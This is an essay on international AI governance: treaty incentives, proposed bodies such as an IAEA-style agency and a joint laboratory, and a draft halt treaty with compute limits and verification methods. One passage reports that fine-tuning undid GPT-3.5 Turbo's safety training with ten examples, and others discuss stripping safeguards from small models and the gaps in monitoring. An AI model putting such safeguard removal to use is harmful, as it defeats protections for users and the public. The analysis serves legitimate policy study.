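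The United States seems not to want new rules from the G20, a group of large economies whose leaders it will host in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Washington would press the other members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The United States has also cut the group's 16 working groups to four tracks, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. In early September, the group's technology ministers agreed on principles for new technologies, which IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) describes as aiming for faster innovation, investment and growth. The G20 can still reach consensus on AI, but so far it has done so on promoting the technology.

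### Consent

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. Suppose three countries would delay dangerous models by at most twelve, six and one months respectively. An agreement among all three can't require more than one month. The two more cautious countries could agree on six months without the third, but if the third delayed by only one month, it would gain five months on them.

Chatham House, a London research institute, calls this the danger of negotiating down to the lowest common denominator, and sees it in the UN's practice of seeking consensus. It also explains why neither leading power will agree to much. The United States hosts most of the largest AI companies and can regulate them by itself, so it has little to gain from letting other countries restrict them. China won't accept inspections that let outsiders see its companies' confidential model weights and training methods.

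The American argument against an international agreement is weaker than it looks. US officials cite competition from China, whose companies they can't regulate, as a reason not to regulate at home. But an international agreement is the usual way to get a rival to accept the same limit. It would be useless to the United States only if America could stay safely ahead for good or if China would cheat.

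Domestic consent is also hard to get. A US president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a formal treaty, or 67 votes if every senator takes part. Presidents can make less formal agreements without that vote, but the next president can usually drop them more easily.

### Enforcement

States that accept a rule may still break it. A large enough penalty would deter them, but somebody has to impose it. The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them.

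Other countries could restrict trade with the offender, but they would then face their own collective action problem. Suppose sanctions by any one of ten countries would deter a violation. Deterrence would be worth 1 to each country, and the sanctions would cost the country imposing them 3. The group would gain 7 overall, but the country that acted would lose 2, so each would prefer to leave the job to another. The cost would be especially high if the offender supplied the AI models or chips that the sanctioning country's economy relied on.

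Weak enforcement matters less if the rivals are in an assurance game, because the threat of a return to racing may be enough to keep them to an agreement. But they still need good information about each other, which governments are also poorly equipped to gather. Chatham House points out that regulators lack the computing power, the experts and often the legal authority to examine frontier models without the developer's help. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement its AI Act, while Chatham House cites an early estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, or about $1.4 billion a day. A regulator doesn't have to match that spending, but to judge a model it needs enough money to test it or to hire someone who can.

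### Speed

The UN appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel almost seventeen months after the Global Digital Compact called for the panel. OpenAI took eleven weeks, less than a sixth of that time, to go from Astra's Critical rating to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Negotiators can write general principles that won't go out of date, as the Council of Europe did, but these give developers little idea of what is prohibited. Precise rules, such as a compute threshold, are easier to check but go out of date sooner. A treaty could leave the details to a technical committee that updates them every few months. But governments would then be agreeing to rules they hadn't seen, and states that guard their freedom of action are unlikely to do that for a technology they consider vital to their security.

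### Different views of the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms may race when only one of them believes the risk is high. States also disagree about how high the risk is, and they fear different things. Bessent worries about the use of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Xi talks about human control, which for a one-party state may include the party's control over what AI tells citizens. Many poorer countries worry more about being left without the technology. All of them can sign a declaration in favour of "safe" AI without agreeing on anything a developer must do differently.

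Better evidence could narrow these differences, but companies hold most of it and have commercial reasons to keep it secret. Chatham House adds that trust in scientific institutions has fallen, so even good evidence may not settle an argument between governments. The need for better evidence is the best argument for the UN panel. That argument is weaker because the United States, which has the most frontier developers, voted against the panel's members.

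### Countries without a seat

Most countries have no frontier AI developer to restrain, so a treaty signed by 150 of them might have almost no effect on the race to develop advanced AI. An agreement between the United States and China could change that race even if no other country were consulted.

Countries outside the AI race still bear its risk, which is an externality on the scale of nations, yet they have few forums where they can object. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them.

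Many countries depend on American or Chinese companies for models, chips and data centres, and Chatham House thinks fear of losing this access has made them less interested in strict rules. Even if Canada's prime minister warns about missing global rules, Canadian businesses still want the newest models. These countries would have more influence if they acted together, for instance by setting common conditions for selling AI in their combined market.

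### Is governance growing elsewhere?

Turbov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that this picture is too gloomy because it covers only the two leading powers. He and his colleagues at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy analysed 1,041 policy documents published over a decade by international bodies, including the UN, the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. They found that very different bodies had arrived at similar priorities, including accountability for algorithms, data protection, help for workers, and cooperation on security, health and climate. They had expected the documents to divide along geopolitical lines.

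Regional organisations use different methods. On transparency, for example, APEC's members stress that a human official must authorise decisions made with AI. ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov calls these approaches functionally equivalent because each lets people examine and challenge a decision. Countries could therefore recognise one another's rules without adopting a single code. He expects this kind of agreement to last because it comes from shared problems rather than a good relationship between two leaders.

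This is good evidence that most governments want similar things from the AI systems they use, but much weaker evidence that anyone is controlling the race. A rule that a bank must explain why its software refused a loan doesn't affect how fast OpenAI trains its next model. The documents also record what governments say they want, which is easier to state than to carry out. Several of the bodies in the study, including NATO and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), are Western forums, so the agreement didn't come purely from the rest of the world.

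One powerful member, the United States, was able to reverse the G20's agenda on AI governance within its year as president, which tests the claim that such cooperation survives political change. Turbov wrote in July that each presidency had built on the last and that the group had deliberately protected AI governance from geopolitical tension. By September, the American presidency was asking members not to create oversight bodies. The older principles remain, and Britain, which takes over next, could return to them.

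The regional bodies may matter more after a serious accident. Chatham House suspects that lasting governance will come only when a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation. The crisis would probably have to be much worse than July's attack on Hugging Face. The United States and China have since agreed to talk and to warn each other, but it isn't clear that the attack was the reason. If a larger accident did persuade governments to cooperate, they would need definitions, tests and working contacts within weeks, and would have to use whatever the safety institutes, the UN panel and the regional bodies had already prepared. This preparation wouldn't help with Bostrom's black ball, where the first accident leaves no chance to respond.

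## What international bodies have been proposed, and how did their models fare?

Researchers have proposed international bodies stronger than the existing ones. Most are modelled on organisations from other fields, whose history gives some idea of what the AI versions could achieve. An early paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), described four models: a commission of scientists, an organisation that sets standards and might check compliance, a partnership that gives more countries access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. Several members of the team worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

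Other proposals go further. Some would send inspectors into data centres, and one would give a single laboratory a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI.

| Proposed body | What it would do | Main precedents | How it could weaken the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Report what experts agree on | The UN's climate panel | Persuade rivals that they share a danger |
| Standards body | Certify countries with good enough rules | Aviation and anti-money-laundering bodies | Shut uncertified countries out of trade |
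| Inspection agency | Check developers and data centres | The UN's nuclear agency | Catch cheats early and cut off their chips |
| Joint laboratory | Study or build advanced AI together | The physics laboratory CERN | Speed up safety research, or replace the rivals |

### A scientific panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, summarises other scientists' findings and does no research of its own. One of its recent assessments had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Government representatives review the key documents line by line, but any change they make must agree with the scientists' full report. This is slow, but a government that has approved every line can't easily dispute the findings later.

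Countries give up little by joining such a panel, because membership doesn't oblige them to do anything. The panel could still affect a race by changing what rivals believe. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, a trusted panel that raised both firms' estimates of the hazard far enough would make restraint possible without any new law. If the evidence pointed to a low risk, the panel's findings would encourage racing instead.

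The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's first report, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention two years later, and few governments now deny that people are warming the planet. Yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since that report. Agreement about the danger isn't enough to bring emissions down when each country does better by leaving the expensive cuts to others.

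An AI panel would also have less to summarise, because there is relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI, according to Ho and colleagues. They add that there is no mature discipline like climate science to protect government-nominated experts from political pressure, and they think smaller and less official panels might keep up better with the technology. The UN's new panel has at least been quick, with its first report ready for the Geneva Dialogue in July, whereas the IPCC takes five to seven years over each full assessment, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

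### Certifying countries

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check that a country's rules for AI developers met a common standard and that the country enforced them. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Governments would still regulate their own developers, which most governments would find easier to accept than foreign inspectors.

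Countries would join to keep selling to the scheme's members. Suppose a country gains 1 by letting its developers race, and earns 5 by selling AI products in equal amounts to ten trading partners. It loses 0.5 each time a partner joins the scheme and closes its market. Losing one partner's market wouldn't outweigh the gain from racing, but losing three would, because the country would lose 1.5. The scheme would therefore be weak until enough countries joined, and a large market would probably have to join first.

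Aviation is the closest precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well countries apply them, and countries can restrict flights from those that don't meet the standards. In May 2021, for example, the United States judged Mexico's oversight of its airlines inadequate. Mexican airlines couldn't add new US routes until September 2023, after Mexico changed its law. Deadly crashes have become much rarer since the 1970s, even though far more people fly.

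Aviation was easier to regulate internationally than AI would be. A plane has to land somewhere, so the destination country can turn it away, but an AI model can do harm in a country that never imported it. Aviation authorities also learned from hundreds of crashes, which would be a dangerous way to learn about a technology that could cause a global catastrophe.

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, shows that a small group of countries can spread its rules widely. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks become wary of doing business there. Ho and colleagues note that many countries outside the group follow its standards because they see it as in their own interest. Many new laws have followed, but in 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the money laundered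 through the financial system. An AI certifier could have the same problem if many countries pass the right laws but few enforce them.

Shipowners can also avoid strict rules by registering their ships in a country with lax ones, so ports now inspect foreign ships themselves. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) credits the aviation and maritime bodies with combining standards, accident investigation and audits into one system, but concludes that AI governance can't simply copy them.

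The most successful use of trade measures was in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Members stopped trading in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. In 1990 they agreed on a fund to cover poorer members' extra costs, and China and India joined over the next two years. Every country eventually ratified the treaty, and together they have phased out almost 99% of the chemicals.

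The Montreal Protocol, however, offered its members an unusually good bargain. Industry developed substitutes for the banned chemicals, so nobody had to give up refrigerators. The ban on trade with non-members cost members little because their own companies could take over the lost sales. Cheating could also be detected. In 2018, scientists found from air measurements that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. A frontier AI model has no harmless substitute that does all the same work, and air sampling cannot detect a secret training run.

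### Inspectors who control access to chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a stricter system that copies two nuclear institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and forbids its members to export nuclear material to non-nuclear countries that don't accept the agency's safeguards. Belfield's AI version has four linked parts:

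- National regulators require notice of large training runs, assess the risks and audit data centres.
- An International AI Agency sets common standards and checks that countries and companies meet them.
- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency has found compliant.
- The United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models together.

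Trager's organisation would judge whole countries, while this agency would also look at individual companies and data centres. It would start with simple checks, such as whether developers had published the safety policies they promised, and much later move on to remote monitoring and inspections of the largest data centres.

The threat to withhold chips gives a country a reason to comply. A country can't easily stockpile them, because each generation is out of date within a few years. Chip suppliers are also easier to organise than nuclear suppliers. Belfield reports that each of the goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

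But this threat works best against the countries that matter least to the race. The Gulf states buy their chips from American companies and would have to take it seriously. The United States designs the chips, so hardly anyone could withhold them from it. Taiwan and the Netherlands control important steps in production, but Taiwan depends on America for its defence. China already can't buy the best chips, so the threat would add little, although a promise to relax the controls might tempt it. Belfield expects the agency to begin with America's allies and exclude China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and American fear of spies. Such an agency could stop third countries from becoming havens for unsafe developers, but it would not affect the main race between countries.

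*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that this and similar proposals depend on monitoring technology that isn't yet good enough.

In 2025, Mark Robinson, who had worked on the international fusion project ITER, proposed another plan, centred on the United States and China, for the UN to convene an International AI Agency. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the two countries would start negotiating at once and have an initial agency by 2028. That is faster than the IAEA was set up. President Eisenhower proposed the nuclear agency in December 1953, and it opened in July 1957. At a similar pace, an AI agency proposed in late 2025 would open in mid-2029. By late 2026, the United States and China had only agreed to hold a dialogue and warn each other about incidents.

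An AI agency that opened on time might still inspect little for years. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and its members did not settle on a model agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s. If an AI agency took as long, it would start full inspections around 2040.

The frequency of inspections would matter as much as their thoroughness. The IAEA aims to detect missing bomb-ready plutonium within about a month, but allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, which takes much longer to turn into a weapon. In the two-firm model, a safe pace at a hazard of 0.06 lasts only if rivals notice cheating within about a year. Yearly inspections would barely be enough, and even monthly ones would seem slow for developers that release a new model every few months.

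### What the weapons treaties achieved

The NPT did better than many people expected. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine, and almost every country belongs to the treaty. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA inspected the sites it had declared, and the world learned the programme's true extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them. In 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later. The IAEA can report such a country to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto a punishment.

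The NPT did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from racing. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 by 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Limiting the two countries' own weapons took separate agreements. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that one of these, the START treaty of 1991, followed nine years of on-and-off negotiation. A treaty for AI chips modelled on the NPT might likewise keep newcomers out while the United States and China kept racing.

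An earlier attempt to control the leaders failed. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN. An international authority would control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, and without Soviet consent the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

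In prisoner's dilemma terms, each side wanted the other to be cautious first, because the side that went first would get the payoff of 1 until the other followed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that they mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics all hurt the plan. One of the works concludes that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. Proposals that freeze today's ranking of AI developers invite the same suspicion.

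Later negotiators made the opposite mistake with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Russia did not admit until 1992 that the programme had existed. Countries negotiated inspections for years until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Belfield notes that the American pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against inspections because it feared losing trade secrets.

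Industry support can also help an arms control treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit private factories. American chemical companies supported the treaty, partly because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, though Syria used chemical weapons after it joined. AI developers guard their secrets closely, so an inspection agency might need to make membership financially worthwhile for companies as well as countries.

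### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

The comparison between AI and nuclear technology holds best for the race itself. Both have peaceful and military uses, could cause a global catastrophe, and need a scarce physical input that few can make. Hatz found that researchers can use well-developed theories of deterrence and stability from the nuclear era to describe how AI differs as well as how it is similar.

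The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest once someone has trained a model. Anyone who steals or downloads the model's weights has the finished product and can copy it for almost nothing, whereas a country that steals bomb designs still has to find uranium. AI chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they don't give off radiation, and they have many innocent uses. Private companies lead the field, and the technology changes faster than nuclear technology did. Experts also still disagree about the danger from AI, while nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do after Hiroshima.

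Belfield accepts some of this but replies that training a frontier model is very tangible. On the trends he cites, the largest training run by 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. An agency could monitor training runs of that size as inspectors monitor uranium enrichment. This reply works as long as dangerous models need huge training runs. Belfield says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites removed that need.

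Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because it is also worth knowing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right, but it also means that a nuclear institution's success is weak evidence that an AI copy would succeed. Many works in the review favour borrowing functions from several organisations over copying one.

### Would restricting open-weight models backfire?

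Most of these plans are meant to stop dangerous AI from spreading, which would eventually mean restricting open-weight models. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that such restrictions could make the world less safe unless governments also offer a supervised alternative.

Gomes bases his argument on the unequal distribution of computing power. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters. Elsewhere, downloading a finished model is often the only way for a country to adapt AI to its own language and keep its data at home. If rich countries cut off access to these models, Gomes expects users to turn to smugglers, foreign providers with lax rules, or tools that nobody monitors. The restriction would then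 reduce what regulators can see more than it reduced the risk.

He also points out that closed models share some of these weaknesses. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own service for customising models to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

Some of Gomes's evidence shows that people evade restrictions on chips and chatbots, but not how many would find a substitute if an open-weight model were never published. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. The cheap attack on GPT-3.5 doesn't make closed models as risky as open ones, because OpenAI can still withdraw a customised model. Gomes concedes that restrictions can reduce real risks when a model has extreme capabilities, so his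 case is strongest for the ordinary models that most countries want.

One proposal is for an international body, similar to the IAEA, that would supervise the hardware on which AI runs. Chips would record how much computing power each large training run used. The body would also check the model's type and size, whether it had passed safety tests, and any limits on its use. A missed report, an unexplained pattern of computing or a credible outside tip would lead to closer scrutiny. A violator would first have to fix the problem. If it didn't, it would lose its certification, and in serious cases member states could cut off its chips.

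Gomes recognises that a government could abuse such a system to spy on researchers or shut down opponents, so no single country or company could order a shutdown. The body would keep records for independent audit, its powers would expire unless members renewed them, and civil society groups would have seats. Regional bodies such as the African Union would do some of the checking so that rich countries didn't control all of it.

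The plan is a sensible way to supervise large training runs, but it doesn't fix the problem he starts with. He notes that people can now run and alter small models on consumer hardware. His first rules would apply only to large training runs and the most capable models, and for years they would not cover chips already in use. The body would probably never learn of someone who strips the safeguards from a small model at home.

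### A joint laboratory

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them. Ho and colleagues suggest a similar project for AI safety, with its own computing power and access to leading companies' models. Countries would join to share the cost and the results. If the project sped up safety research, it would make pacing more attractive to every developer. But companies might refuse to share their models. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful, though joint appointments might help with this.

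CERN has been a great scientific success, best known for discovering the Higgs boson in 2012. It publishes its findings, which few governments would allow for the most capable AI. Political conflict has affected even CERN, which ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the war in Ukraine. ITER includes the United States, China and Russia, but it is far behind schedule. Its members once hoped to start the reactor in 2016 and now plan to begin research in 2034. A physics project can survive an 18-year delay, but the same delay would make an AI project irrelevant unless everyone else had stopped.

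Belfield thinks a joint American and Chinese project to build frontier AI is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI matters too much for national security. His allied project looks more like the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States developed with partner countries and a private contractor, and which became notorious for delays and cost overruns. He ranks this option above a purely private or national project for safety and legitimacy, but last for feasibility. An allied project would reduce competition among the partners but might increase competition with China.

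*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international body that would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud companies to block any other training run above 10²⁴ operations, a limit related to the halt agreement proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MAGIC would first try to build safe versions of existing models, and would move on to more capable ones only after proving that the last step was safe. As long as its monopoly held, it would have no rivals and so no reason to race.

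Governments would find it much harder to create the monopoly today than in 2023. The proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and GPT-4 had already used about twenty times as much computing power as the limit allows. The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, the limit would have to drop to about 1.25 × 10²³ after three years to have the same effect. Companies with trillion-dollar valuations would lose the right to train new frontier models. Hausenloy and colleagues say they don't address whether such a ban is politically feasible.

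If governments managed it anyway, the world's most powerful technology would belong to one organisation with no competitor to expose its mistakes. *Taking control* (2023), which makes the same proposal, claims that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of advanced AI. But its members would be governments, and some, including China's, aren't democratic. The laboratory would also keep its staff in separate groups and could have them imprisoned for revealing secrets, so outsiders would find it hard to learn of any abuse. The host country might be tempted to seize the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest neutral Singapore as a possible site, but a neutral host could not defend the laboratory against a great power.

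Hausenloy and colleagues also consider splitting the work among a small network of laboratories, which would spread power a little but make secrets harder to protect. Another option is to require approval from every major member for each large training run. Any of them could then stop a dangerous project, but could also block a useful one to extract a concession. Concentrated power is already a problem, since a few companies decide what to build, but those companies have rivals and answer to courts, while a world monopoly might have neither check.

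### Paying countries to join

All of these bodies except the scientific panel would ask countries to give something up, usually in return for a share of the benefits. The NPT was a similar bargain, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. The countries with weapons promised to pursue disarmament, which many other countries think they have failed to do.

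Suppose the winner of an AI race gets 100, but the race has a 30% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves everyone with 0.

| | Chance of winning if there is no disaster | Expected value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60% | 42 |
| Main rival | 35% | 24.5 |
| Everyone else | 5% | 3.5 |

The three can expect 70 in total from racing. If a joint, careful programme cut the chance of disaster to 5%, it would be worth 95, enough to give each party what it expected from racing and leave 25 to share. Everyone else would need only a small share, because it had little chance of winning. The deal breaks down if the leader and its rival are too confident. If the leader thought it had a 90% chance and its rival thought it had a 50% chance, they would demand 63 and 35. With the 3.5 for everyone else, the total would be 101.5, more than the 95 available.

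"Chips for Peace", a scheme that Cullen O'Keefe published in 2024, is one attempt to put such a bargain into practice. Its name recalls "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's proposal for the IAEA. According to Hatz, members would commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of AI widely, and limiting non-members' access to chips and other essential inputs. A government would have to join to get more AI and keep its access to chips.

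Someone would have to pay for the benefits. Belfield mentions a French proposal called "1% AI" to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries. An early estimate put investment by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026. At that level, a 1% contribution from those companies alone would raise about $5.3 billion a year. That could build useful data centres, but Ho and colleagues warn that many countries also lack the training, reliable infrastructure and local businesses needed to use AI well.

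The form in which members receive benefits also matters. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. A country that received the weights of a powerful model could likewise remove the safeguards and use the model as it liked. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan suggests a safer approach. It can supply countries with reactor fuel so that they don't need enrichment technology, which could also be used to make a bomb. An AI agency could similarly let members use a model on supervised servers without handing over its weights. Members would then depend on the agency, or whoever ran the servers, to keep the service going.

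The reward is also worth less if a country can get it elsewhere. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that 29 countries, not including the United States, founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, with its headquarters in China. If China and the United States compete for members, each has a reason to offer more technology and ask for fewer safety rules. Chinese developers also publish strong open-weight models that anyone can download without signing anything. A government that can get a good enough model for free has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for a better one.

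## What would a treaty to halt AI development contain, and could it be verified?

A halt agreement would stop the development of advanced AI everywhere until researchers knew how to do it safely, whereas a joint laboratory would let it continue in one place. Scher and colleagues, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the fullest draft agreement in November 2025, with fifteen articles and commentary. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think the halt might have to last decades.

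### What the draft would forbid

The main rule limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions |

The treaty would treat models from before it took effect separately, because many are open-weight and nobody can recall them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using them, but further training would be limited to 10²³ operations. This leaves room for ordinary fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computing power, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.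 For a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, 1% would be 5 × 10²², which is within the limit but would still need approval.

To get approval, a developer would have to open all its training code and data to inspectors, and an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would have to agree in writing. The treaty's technical staff could exempt things like self-driving cars and medical technology.

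Under the second rule, anyone who owned a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it at a declared site that inspectors could visit. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy any.

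The third rule would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered sites, and more powerful or efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

Scher and colleagues admit that under such a treaty the world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. They also acknowledge that inspections could expose secrets and that governments could abuse some of their new powers.

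### Who would decide?

An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. The Council would be small so that it could change the rules quickly. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a compute limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. Other countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them, so a country that joined could later be bound by rules that only the United States and China had accepted.

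The need for consensus weakens the draft's provision for "challenge inspections". A country would have to open a suspicious site within 24 hours of a call for an inspection, but only the full Council could make that call. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of a site on its own territory. This part of the draft is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody has yet used the Convention's power to call one.

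The two countries would have to rely on their own intelligence services instead, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both. Either could then catch the other cheating without the Council's permission. But the Council couldn't formally find one of its own members guilty unless that member agreed.

### How much could sixteen chips do?

In training, an H100 can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so sixteen can manage 6.4 × 10¹⁵. To reach the level at which monitoring begins, they would need

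10²² / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or about 18 days.

The forbidden level is a hundred times higher and would take an undeclared cluster about five years to reach. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and get 7.3 days for the lower level and two years for the forbidden one. On either estimate, the cluster's owner could train small models freely but would need years to train a forbidden one.

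But a developer with 100,000 such chips in a large data centre could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about seven hours, so inspectors would have to watch large sites continuously.

### Why restrict research as well?

Better algorithms would weaken the 10²⁴ limit, just as they would weaken the one proposed for MAGIC. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would need one twenty-seventh as many after three years, or 3.7 × 10²², and sixteen chips could train it in 67 days instead of five years. After a little over four years, it would need 10²² operations and could be trained without permission.

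The Council could keep lowering the limits, but inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of normal progress.

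The research ban is meant to slow algorithmic progress. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If algorithms then improved at a tenth of the old rate, the 27-fold gain would take 30 years instead of three. That would make a long halt much more plausible, but the guess is speculative, and AI systems might do the work of the researchers who quit.

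Chip limits would do little to enforce the research ban. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. The draft leaves twice that amount unmonitored. Researchers would still need bigger clusters to test ideas at scale, since many that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones.

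### What could inspectors check today?

Verification would combine several kinds of evidence, and some of the tools don't exist yet.

| What inspectors check | Usable now | Still to be built or proved |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Export controls, trade data, sales records | A worldwide chip registry |
| Sites | Visits, satellite images, electricity data | A reliable way to find small clusters |
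| Use of chips | Cloud companies' records, detection of training at cooperative sites | Secure meters in chips, proof of what a chip was used for |
| People | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence gathering | Trustworthy automatic review of code and of AI use |

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Older ones are harder because manufacturers' records show who first bought a chip, but inspectors would also need to know where it went. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower number would be enough for 6,250 clusters of sixteen chips.

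A trusted server could help to verify a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this method as feasible soon and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method would work best for chips whose owners cooperated.

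Existing technology is enough to inspect a data centre if inspectors know where it is. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Such a site needs large power lines and gives off heat that satellites can see. Intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 chips too. Sixteen chips are harder to find because they draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Inspectors also can't tell from electricity data alone whether a computer is training an AI or simulating the climate.

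The draft's deadline for registering small clusters is too optimistic. Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but under the timetable in the draft's appendix, authorities would not find the smallest ones until the second year. They would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth day, and more than 100 by the hundredth. Most chips are in large clusters, so inspectors would quickly cover most of the world's computing power but still miss many small sites.

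### Can a chip show what it was used for?

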